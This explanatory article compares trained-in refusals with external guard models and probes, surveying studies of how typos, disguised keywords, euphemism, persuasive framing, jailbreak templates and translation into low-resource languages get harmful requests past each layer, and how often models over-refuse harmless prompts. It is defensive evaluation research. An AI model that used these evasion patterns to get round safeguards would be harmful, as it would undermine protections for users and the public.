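# Refusals Trained Into AI Models Compared With External Safety Filters Under Distribution Shift

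## Two ways to make an AI system refuse, and how inputs shift

A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of what it can write would help a person do harm, so the companies that offer such models set policies on what their systems should not help with. They enforce these policies in two ways. Developers can train the model to decline harmful requests itself (a trained-in refusal). They can also add an external filter, a separate system that checks the request or the answer and can block it, cut it short or send it elsewhere. Many external filters are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*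 and point out that company policy sets the aims of both.

Both safeguards learn from examples, and no set of examples covers everything people will type. Researchers call the difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it receives in use distribution shift. For example, a guard model that learned from short English questions may receive a long conversation in Swahili. Someone who wants a harmful answer may also cause this shift on purpose, by looking for a form of the request that neither safeguard recognises. A way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

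### One request's path through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a company's chat assistant about a toxic chemical. If the company rents an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft filters both the user's prompt and the model's reply with an ensemble of classification models that look for specific categories of harm. If the text exceeds the severity threshold for a category such as violence, Microsoft's system blocks the call and returns an error that names the category. The default threshold is "medium" for both prompts and replies.

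If the question passes, the model receives it along with the operator's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a trained-in refusal is a reply that declines the request. The software doesn't mark refusals as different from other text, so testers who want to count them usually need another classifier to recognise them.

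An output filter then checks the reply. Some filters wait for the whole text, which works when the program receiving the reply can wait too. Chat products show words as the model generates them, so a filter that waits would catch harmful text only after the user had seen it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore describes two kinds of guard model, one that judges finished text and one that scores each token as it arrives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, also describes checking the output as the model streams it, with a separate classifier for the input.

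Newer systems add stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes small classifiers that monitor the internal activity of the two larger GPT-5.6 models while they generate a reply. If the classifiers detect a warning sign, the system stops streaming the reply, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A fast topic classifier also scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and sends matches to a slower model that can block the answer. Engineers use the term "cascade" for a system that runs a check needing little compute before one that needs more.

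To interpret test results, readers need to know which layers were tested. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content evaluations on the model with system-level safeguards off. The scores therefore measure only the trained-in refusals, and the product would refuse or block more disallowed requests than they suggest.

### How developers train a refusal

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model prompts with target replies and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each successive word of the target more probable. If some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, the model learns to decline. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training data was often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

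*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) partly explains what a model learns when so few examples produce such a good result. The study splits the refusals in safety datasets into the stock statement that declines and the rationale that explains why, and trains models on one or the other. The stock statements caused false refusals by encouraging models to rely on superficial cues. Models trained only on the rationales refused fewer harmless requests and rarely became less safe. A model that relies on superficial cues should also make the opposite error and answer harmful requests that lack the usual cues.

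*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tries to put the policy itself into the training examples. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy text to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model with access to the policy removes unsafe answers. The training example pairs the recorded reasoning and answer with the original prompt, without the policy, so the trained model has to recall the rules for itself.

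In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but scores low on h, so its reward is also low. A refusal that gives its reasons and points to a safe alternative can score much higher.

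They designed this reward to replace an older target that had proved brittle. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness with two requests for the same technical information, sent to o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model from early 2025. o3 fully answered the request that read like a neutral calculation and refused the one that hinted at misuse. If a refusal depends on how the user's purpose sounds, rewording the request can prevent it.

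The grader matters as much as the reward formula. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the guard model graded a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, during training. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Before this training, the model refused 12.9% of the prompts, and an independent guard model rated 64.7% of its replies safe. With a reward for safety alone, refusals rose to 96.6% and the safety score to 100%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3% and the safety score 98.1%, though a stricter judge, a much larger Qwen model, rated 86.5% of those replies safe. So a model can answer most harmful prompts with something harmless instead of refusing, and a low refusal rate on a harmful test set does not necessarily mean that the model is unsafe.

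A model trained against a guard may inherit the guard's blind spots. OpenAI says it keeps its models' biology safety training separate from its classifiers' training "to decorrelate our safeguards". How often the two layers fail on the same inputs is an empirical question.

### How developers train a guard model

A guard model needs a written policy, a large body of labelled text and a rule for turning its output into a decision. Qwen3Guard's policy lists eight categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation, plus a label for jailbreak attempts in requests. The Qwen team collected more than 1.19 million samples, some from human annotators and some synthetic. It labelled them by a vote among several Qwen models and checked the votes against a small hand-labelled set. It also translated material into 15 more languages. The team wrote similarly worded pairs of safe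 and unsafe prompts so that the guard would not learn to associate harmless verbs or sentence patterns with the label "unsafe".

That precaution addresses a known weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) argues that the usual training objective, predicting a label from a text, leaves guard models overconfident, reliant on shortcut features, and sensitive to where in a text the evidence of harm appears. The study proposes an alternative, LLaDA-Guard, which picks the label that better explains the text. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Overconfidence is a practical problem for a filter because the operator relies on its scores to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* found shortcut learning in trained-in refusals too, so there is no reason to expect a change of wording to affect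 only one of the two layers.

A newer type of guard, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a policy from the developer at the time of use and reasons about whether a text breaks it. The developer can therefore revise the policy without any training. However, according to OpenAI's technical report on the model, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and use a lot of computing power.

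### What each layer can see and change

The model works with the whole context, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns, attached documents and its own half-written reply. If it can understand an oddly written request well enough to answer it, it also has what it needs to recognise the harm, though it may not use it. It can also give a general explanation and leave out the dangerous detail, whereas a filter can only pass, stop or reroute what the model has written.

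Changing a trained-in refusal generally means retraining the model. OpenAI has partly avoided this by training a model to apply more than one boundary. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies a more conservative boundary to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The operator can choose between boundaries, but only those the model was trained to apply. A business that rents a model has even less control. Dai and colleagues had several models repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social issues every two weeks during the summer of 2025, and found that GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related material rose substantially in August without any announcement.

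An external filter is easier to replace than a trained refusal. Anthropic's classifiers learn from synthetic data that another model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, the developers can revise the list and retrain the classifier without changing the guarded model. But a filter judges only the text it receives. An input filter has to decide before the model answers, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that public test sets are inconsistent about how it should treat borderline prompts. Under some, the prompt should pass because the model is assumed to answer it safely, while under others it should be blocked. An output filter that sees only the answer can't take the request into account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks in which the reply looked harmless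 unless it was read alongside the request, so Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers, which judge the two together.

Probes are hard to classify as either part of the model or an external filter, because they are small classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that take activations from a middle layer of Google's model, compute a score between 0 and 1, and trigger a safeguard if the score exceeds a threshold. The model has to produce the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The paper's best probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to run a language model as the filter.

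A probe functions as an external filter because developers train it separately, it has its own threshold, and removing it leaves the model's replies unchanged. But all its information about the text comes from the guarded model's activations. If those activations don't reflect that a request is harmful, the probe may have little to detect. Operators also can't reuse a probe on the next model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes new activation classifiers for each model.

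### Four shifts, and who causes them

Tests of these systems repeatedly use four kinds of shift, which attackers often combine. A reworded request keeps its language and aim but changes its vocabulary, tone or framing. A translated request carries the same content in another language, perhaps one that is rare in the training data. An encoded request has been put into a cipher, broken into fragments or turned into a picture, and must be decoded before its meaning is clear. In an indirect request, the harm lies in the purpose, or in how several innocent-looking steps fit together, rather than in the wording. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on indirect conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

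The information available to each layer suggests where it should perform poorly. Rewording should weaken whichever layer relies more on surface cues, and translation should weaken whichever was trained on less text in that language. The model itself should handle encoded requests better than a small guard model that cannot decode them. A filter that checks one message at a time has almost no information it can use to detect an indirect request. Tests do not always confirm these expectations.

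It also matters whether someone causes the shift to defeat the safeguard. In ordinary shift, such as when a product opens in a new country or users start pasting in whole documents, nobody chose the new inputs for that purpose, so an average error rate describes the problem fairly, and training on the new kind of input often helps. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and found that existing designs did poorly on long ones, but new designs fixed most of this problem. They tested separately on known jailbreaks and on prompts from automated red teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that get past the safeguard. They report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

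An adversary looks for requests that a safeguard misses and reuses them. Suppose a safeguard misses 2% of the disguised requests in a test. For ordinary traffic, that is a 2% error rate. But someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and a patient attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. OpenAI therefore uses a worst-case rule to score GPT-6 Astra against adaptive attackers. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts an attacker is allowed.

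### Counting errors, and the threshold

Three measures recur in the literature, and an invented example shows how they fit together. A tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to a system whose input filter screens each request before it reaches the model. The filter scores each request between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a threshold. The tester runs the test at three thresholds.

| Filter threshold | Harmful: filter blocks | Harmful: model declines | Harmful: harmful answer | Harmless: filter blocks | Harmless: model declines |
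|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 2 |

The block rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, which is 80% in the middle row. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer, which is 9% in the same row. The two do not add up to 100% because the model declines some of the requests that the filter lets through. A test of a guard model alone can therefore give only a block rate, and the remainder is not the attack success rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses. In the middle row, it is 9% for the whole system, and the filter accounts for 6 of those 9 points.

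Down the table, the attack success rate falls from 15% to 3% while the false-positive rate climbs from 4% to 24%, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. Some harmful requests look mild, and some harmless ones look alarming. For example, a defender testing a company's own network asks much the same things as an intruder. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the filter misclassifies some requests, and moving the threshold only changes which ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a filter that separates the two groups better. Trained-in refusals face the same trade-off, but the training data and the reward set the balance, so an operator cannot adjust it from one day to the next.

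The line between safe and unsafe text also depends on whose policy is applied. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a test set with a strict definition of harm, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that the model flags with the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and a perfect score is 100. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation test set, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. A guard model may therefore score poorly on a benchmark because it follows a different policy.

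Testing a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests also makes it look better than it would in real traffic, where harm is rare. OpenAI estimated, for instance, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would contain a reply that breaks its harassment policy. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the filter in the middle row would block 80 of them along with about 6,000 harmless requests, so nearly 99% of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

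Developers therefore tend to limit false positives first. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on benign traffic. In their early comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before measuring how well it withstood attack. At that rate, the 6,000 wrongly blocked requests would fall to about 100, but the limit would constrain how many harmful requests the filter could catch.

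## Reworded requests: tests of guard models and of trained refusals

Rewording a request takes no technical skill, and people often misspell words, write in slang or use euphemisms without trying to get past a safeguard. A safeguard that responds to the meaning of a request should produce the same result after such changes.

### Typos, disguised keywords and veiled language

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 15 models on altered prompts. Thirteen were guard models, and the other two were the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with two different moderation prompts. The test prompts were the 100 blatantly unsafe English prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and a control set of 100 safe ones. Bassani and Sanchez put one typo in each keyword, or disguised the keywords while keeping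 them readable to a person. They also rewrote each harmful prompt by hand, using euphemism and metaphor, because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

The table gives the results for six of the guards, in percent. For typos and disguised keywords, a harmful prompt counts as missed if at least one altered version of it got past the guard.

| Guard model | Harmful missed: unchanged | Harmful missed: typos | Harmful missed: disguised keywords | Harmful missed: veiled | Harmless flagged: mixed typos | Harmless flagged: lookalike characters |
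|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1 | 20 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 21 |
| Llama Guard Defensive (Nvidia) | 0 | 24 | 30 | 21 | 3 | 49 |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3 | 47 | 64 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 0 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 92 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B (IBM) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 99 |

Llama Guard 3 8B missed one harmful prompt in its plain form and 32 in veiled form. It accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads from the Hugging Face model library by February 2025. An operator can correct some typos before the text reaches the filter, but veiled wording contains no errors for a spelling checker to correct.

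The four Granite Guardian models held up best on harmful prompts. On typos and disguised keywords, this was partly because they flagged unusual text regardless of its meaning. One of them flagged half of the harmless prompts with mixed typos, and all four flagged at least 92% of the harmless prompts with lookalike characters. Their results on veiled harmful prompts are more promising, as they missed between 3% and 9%. However, the study included no veiled harmless prompts, so the models may also be flagging euphemism regardless of its meaning.

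Bassani and Sanchez also show how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. They put each of 100 harmful requests into 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting prompts on average, but every request got past it with at least one template. Every request also got past eight other guard models with at least one template. The test covered only the guards, so these are miss rates, not attack success rates.

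### Public benchmarks and new prompts

A guard may do well on a test because its developer trained it on the same prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this by running ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. About half of the new prompts put a harmful request in a business or research setting.

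Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest gap, 57.2 points. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts and 49.7% of the new ones correctly, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose a guard. In 11.1% of cases, the Granite model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. It labeled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts as safe, which suggests that many of its errors were outputs with no usable verdict.

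Young suggests that guards may have learned the public prompts during training, but grants that the data cannot prove it. The suspicion is reasonable, since Sangfor, a security company, trained its production guard partly on samples from public safety benchmarks, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). But Young's public set also includes about 500 harmless prompts, which most guards correctly allow with ease, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. A permissive guard would therefore score higher on the public set even if it had not learned any of the prompts during training.

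Young's other figures allow a rough correction that counts only harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B appears to lose 26 points, from 51.1% to 24.8%. But it caught about 22% of the public harmful prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so the gap mostly disappears. Qwen3Guard still has a large gap, since it caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts and at most 36% of the new ones.

The new prompts may also be harder to judge, which could explain even this larger gap. Many are questions that a supplier or a researcher might honestly ask, and a guard with a permissive policy may pass them by design. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests the effect of framing alone, using versions of public benchmark requests that add an argument for why the request is legitimate. Of the requests that Llama Guard 3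 flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% in the persuasive version. Framing alone can therefore cause a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's.

The best evidence of memorisation comes from Bassani and Sanchez, who tested four Granite Guardian models on a published jailbreak that relies on nested fiction. The models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts placed inside the jailbreak, but they usually flagged harmless prompts inside it too. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, the models missed between 29% and 98% of the harmful prompts, as we would expect if they had memorised the original text.

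Guards can also miss requests whose form or content is unfamiliar. Sangfor monitored its guard in production from April to June 2026 and studied six of the threats that got through. Three had an unfamiliar form, such as a request rewritten in classical Chinese, and three had unfamiliar content, such as help with gambling. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of content, using new prompts generated from more than 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and education. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 81.6 on cybersecurity but 13.8 on code generation, although the prompts were equally new in both fields. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored at least 63.8 in every field, so new prompts alone don't make every guard fail.

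Memorisation probably explains part of the gap for some guards, but we can't tell from Young's figures how large that part is. A cleaner test would be to reword the public prompts themselves and compare each guard's results on the original and reworded versions.

### Predicting a guard's errors on unseen data

Some operators can't check their guard's verdicts, because their privacy commitments forbid anyone to read customers' prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second model could predict if a guard's verdict is correct, given the input and the verdict. They trained this model only on labelled public data. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, the researchers held out each of 13 datasets in turn, so that the model never trained on the kind of data it had to judge.

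The guards did poorly on this mixture. Averaged over the 13 datasets, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B was right 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard 8B 68% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 69%. Each missed between 46% and 59% of the inputs it should have flagged. Several of the datasets test for instructions hidden in documents or emails, which are quite different from the harm categories in a typical guard's policy, so these figures don't measure how often the guards miss ordinary harmful requests.

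The best predictors used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with ten labelled examples in its prompt. They correctly judged whether a verdict was right 84%, 79% and 83% of the time for the three guards. A verdict has only two possible values, so an operator who knows it is wrong also knows the right one. A predictor that is right 84% of the time therefore amounts to a guard with the same accuracy, but it requires a call to a much larger model. For Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 predictors did better than trusting every verdict on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

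Faulkner and colleagues also used the labelled data to train predictors that needed less compute and estimated the probability that each verdict was correct. These probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, so an operator could not use them to estimate the guard's overall accuracy. They were more useful for ranking the verdicts by reliability. With the best predictor for each guard, an operator who tolerates a 10% error rate could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts automatically and send the rest to a stronger check.

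### Training a guard to treat paraphrases alike

Wording also affects guards that check the model's answer. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard assigned a safety score of 0.98 to the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe. Both replies decline a request, but the second contains the word "unsafe".

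Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm tested six guard models on paraphrased answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language. They measured how often at least one paraphrase of an answer changed the guard's verdict. This happened less than 1% of the time when the guard had been confident that the original answer was safe, and between 36% and 75% of the time when it had been confident that the answer was unsafe. The second group may have included few answers, since some of its rates were exactly 50%, 60% and 75%.

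Some of these score changes may also be justified. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and it made mistakes. In one published pair, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase is a normal security instruction, so a higher score seems reasonable.

Their remedy trains the guard to give all versions of an answer the same score:

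1. A language model paraphrases an answer several times and discards versions that it judges to have a different meaning. The guard gives each remaining version a safety score p between 0 and 1.
2. The training program converts each score to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores crowded near 0 or 1. It then checks whether the set has a long tail on one side.
3. The program chooses a single target score p̂ for the whole set. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, it takes a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, it takes a high one, such as the 75th. For a roughly symmetric set it takes a target slightly below the middle, such as the 40th.
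4. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance from the target, L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|, where n is the number of versions.

Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The two high scores form a tail on the safe side, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.12, and training pulls those two scores down. Using the mean, 0.37, as the target would pull the three low scores up. Pinneri and Louizos also tried the mean and found that it generally raised scores. Some guards no longer rated any paraphrase as confidently unsafe. The guards changed their verdicts less often, but mainly because they classified more answers as safe, and their accuracy fell.

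With the skew-based target, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 8B and from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, rose by about one to three points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. But the method uses no human labels, so it does not check whether the shared verdict is right. After training, ShieldGemma 2B was the most consistent of the six guards but still classified fewer than half of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

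The results were also mixed on styles that were not in the guards' training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. All six guards became more stable on answers they had confidently rated unsafe, but three became less stable on answers they had confidently rated safe. For Granite Guardian 8B, the rate of changed verdicts on these safe-rated answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The training seems to have made at least some guards less sensitive to the particular kinds of paraphrase it included, rather than to wording in general.

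Pinneri and Louizos also found that rescaling a guard's scores without this training lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 50% to 3% among answers that ShieldGemma had rated as ambiguous. This apparent improvement comes from a change in which answers count as ambiguous. Rescaling of this kind never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot have changed any verdict.

### Refusals triggered by alarming words

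Early tests of how wording affects trained-in refusals mainly measured false positives. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous and similar unsafe prompts that a model should refuse, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists 450 items, gives results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, which means it now does little to distinguish the best models from one another. OR-Bench, also from 2024, applied the same idea on a larger scale.

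Both benchmarks score each prompt separately, so they can show that a model refuses too often but not whether it responds consistently when a request is reworded. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measures this consistency using 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar datasets, with five paraphrases generated for each prompt. Filtering for similar meaning and harmlessness left about 10,000 prompts.

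Of the nine models, Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of these prompts and Llama 2 7B refused 59.1%. The other seven refused far fewer, from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 8.2% for OpenAI's o3, with Qwen 3 8B at 4.7%. Wording mattered even for a model that rarely refused. In one analysis, Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of close paraphrases with riskier-sounding words, compared with 4.7% of prompts overall.

Their measure of consistency is harder to interpret. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They compute a score from differences in the model's internal representations of the words, its next-word probabilities and how well it predicts each text. They call a refusal seriously confused if the score reaches 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were seriously confused, compared with 0.4%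 of Qwen's. This suggests that a model's refusal rate is a poor indicator of whether its refusals are consistent. But the score rises as the differences between the refused and accepted prompts grow, and the accepted prompts need not be paraphrases of the refused one. Anonto and colleagues don't report the simpler figure of how often a model accepted one version of a prompt and refused another.

Mishra and colleagues built a newer set of harmless prompts by changing one or two words in ordinary instructions to make them sound violent or criminal. Most of the 15 open models they tested refused few of these prompts, with a median refusal rate of 4%. Qwen3-8B, for instance, declined to help with a plan to "assassinate" procrastination, then offered a plan to overcome it.

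### Both layers on the same reworded requests

Most of these studies test one layer at a time. Mishra and colleagues tested both on the same prompts. They used the 15 models, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, to test trained refusals, and Llama Guard 3 8B as the guard model. They ran the two layers separately, so the study doesn't show how a combined system would perform.

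The models' refusal rates depended strongly on the kind of rewording:

| Harmful requests | Median refusal rate | Range across 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 94% | 62–98% |
| Slang, dialect, misspellings and other surface changes | 65% | 32–79% |
| Jailbreak-style rewriting | 24% | 8–83% |
| Persuasive framing | 5% | 1–42% |

The plain requests came from different datasets, so wording may not explain the whole drop in the other rows. Even so, refusals dropped much less with bad spelling and slang than with a plausible excuse. This fits the weakness Yuan and colleagues described in o3, whose refusals depended on how the user's purpose sounded.

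Persuasive framing defeated Llama Guard 3 almost as thoroughly as it defeated the refusals, as the guard model's 11% result shows. Llama Guard 3 did better on jailbreak-style rewriting, where it flagged 57% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. The models refused a median of 24% of those harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones.

These refusal rates understate how safe the models were. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They had another language model read 135 replies counted as answers, and it found harmful help in only 13. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. A guard model, by contrast, can't partly miss a request.

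To make the comparison fairer, Mishra and colleagues set the guard's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as each model refused, usually about one in twenty. Llama Guard 3 then caught a median of 39.5% of the harmful reworded requests, compared with 32.1% for the models' own refusals. It did clearly better than nine of the models and clearly worse than two. A simple probe at the end of the request, trained on 4,000 examples, caught 31.5%, no better than the refusals. The guard has a real but modest advantage, which would probably shrink with better labels, because the phrase list used to identify refusals missed some.

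Llama Guard 3 still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones after rewording, even when its verdict changed. Lowering the threshold might therefore recover the missed requests, but it would also flag many harmless ones if many users write in unusual ways. When Mishra and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged 37% of the harmless prompts with alarming words or jailbreak-style wording.

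## Translated requests: refusals and filters across languages

A plainly worded, correctly spelled request in Somali can still differ from almost everything a safeguard was trained on. Models learn languages from their general training text, which covers far more languages than the examples developers use to teach refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of whether open models refuse in Somali what they refuse in English, cites a 2025 survey that found safety research still strongly centred on English. A model may therefore understand a harmful request well enough to answer it, despite having been trained on few refusals in that language. A guard model trained on little text in the language may not understand the request at all.

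### Recognising harm without refusing

A language is low-resource if little text exists to train a model on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested models in 23 languages and found that they refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training text. The researchers scored harmless prompts separately to check whether the models were simply losing the ability to follow instructions, but the models kept answering them.

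The models' internal activations could still be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The study measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and in several cases it was high even though the refusal rate was low.

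The harm scores were also smaller in low-resource languages, and this could affect probes, which read the same activations. A probe could score harmful requests in such a language above harmless ones and still miss most of them, because their scores fell below a threshold that the operator had chosen using English text. The operator could lower the threshold for that language, but would need labelled examples in it to know how far.

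### From 2023 to current models

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user wasn't trying to get around the safeguards. When the researchers combined translation with malicious instructions, ChatGPT gave unsafe output 80.9% of the time and GPT-4 40.7%.

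At least one developer has mostly closed this gap for widely used languages. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for seven languages. The table shows error rates in percent for that model and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Error | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Hindi | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: harmful answer to a harmful request | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
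| Opus 4.6: refusal of a harmless request | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Sonnet 4.5: harmful answer to a harmful request | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.66 | 1.54 | 2.08 | 2.91 | 1.96 |
| Sonnet 4.5: refusal of a harmless request | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Sonnet 4.5 followed the familiar pattern and gave the fewest harmful answers in English. Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. In Arabic, it gave harmful answers about a seventh as often as in English, but it also refused three times as many harmless requests. It may be more cautious in Arabic without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Russian, though, it gave fewer harmful answers than in English and refused about as many harmless requests, which caution can't explain.

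These differences are small, and Anthropic omits the error bars for individual languages. The grader may also have affected the differences. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports replacing the AI model that graded these tests because it could mark moderate violations as harmless. If the old grader made this mistake more often in some languages, those languages would look safer than they were. All seven languages have plenty of training text, so the table doesn't show whether the 2023 gap persists in languages with less, such as Zulu.

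Newer system cards give less detail. In April 2026, Anthropic reported minimal differences between languages in how often Claude Mythos Preview refused harmless requests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave only combined figures for the seven languages. Without a system prompt or production filters, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. The combined figure can hide a weak result in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, one could be at 75% if the other six averaged about 98%. In June, Anthropic also combined the languages when it tested Claude Fable 5 with its filters active, so the results don't show how well the filters work in any one language.

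Independent testers have covered more languages, but with older models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which people checked replies in ten languages from Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models from 2024. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. The models did worst on jailbreak attempts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

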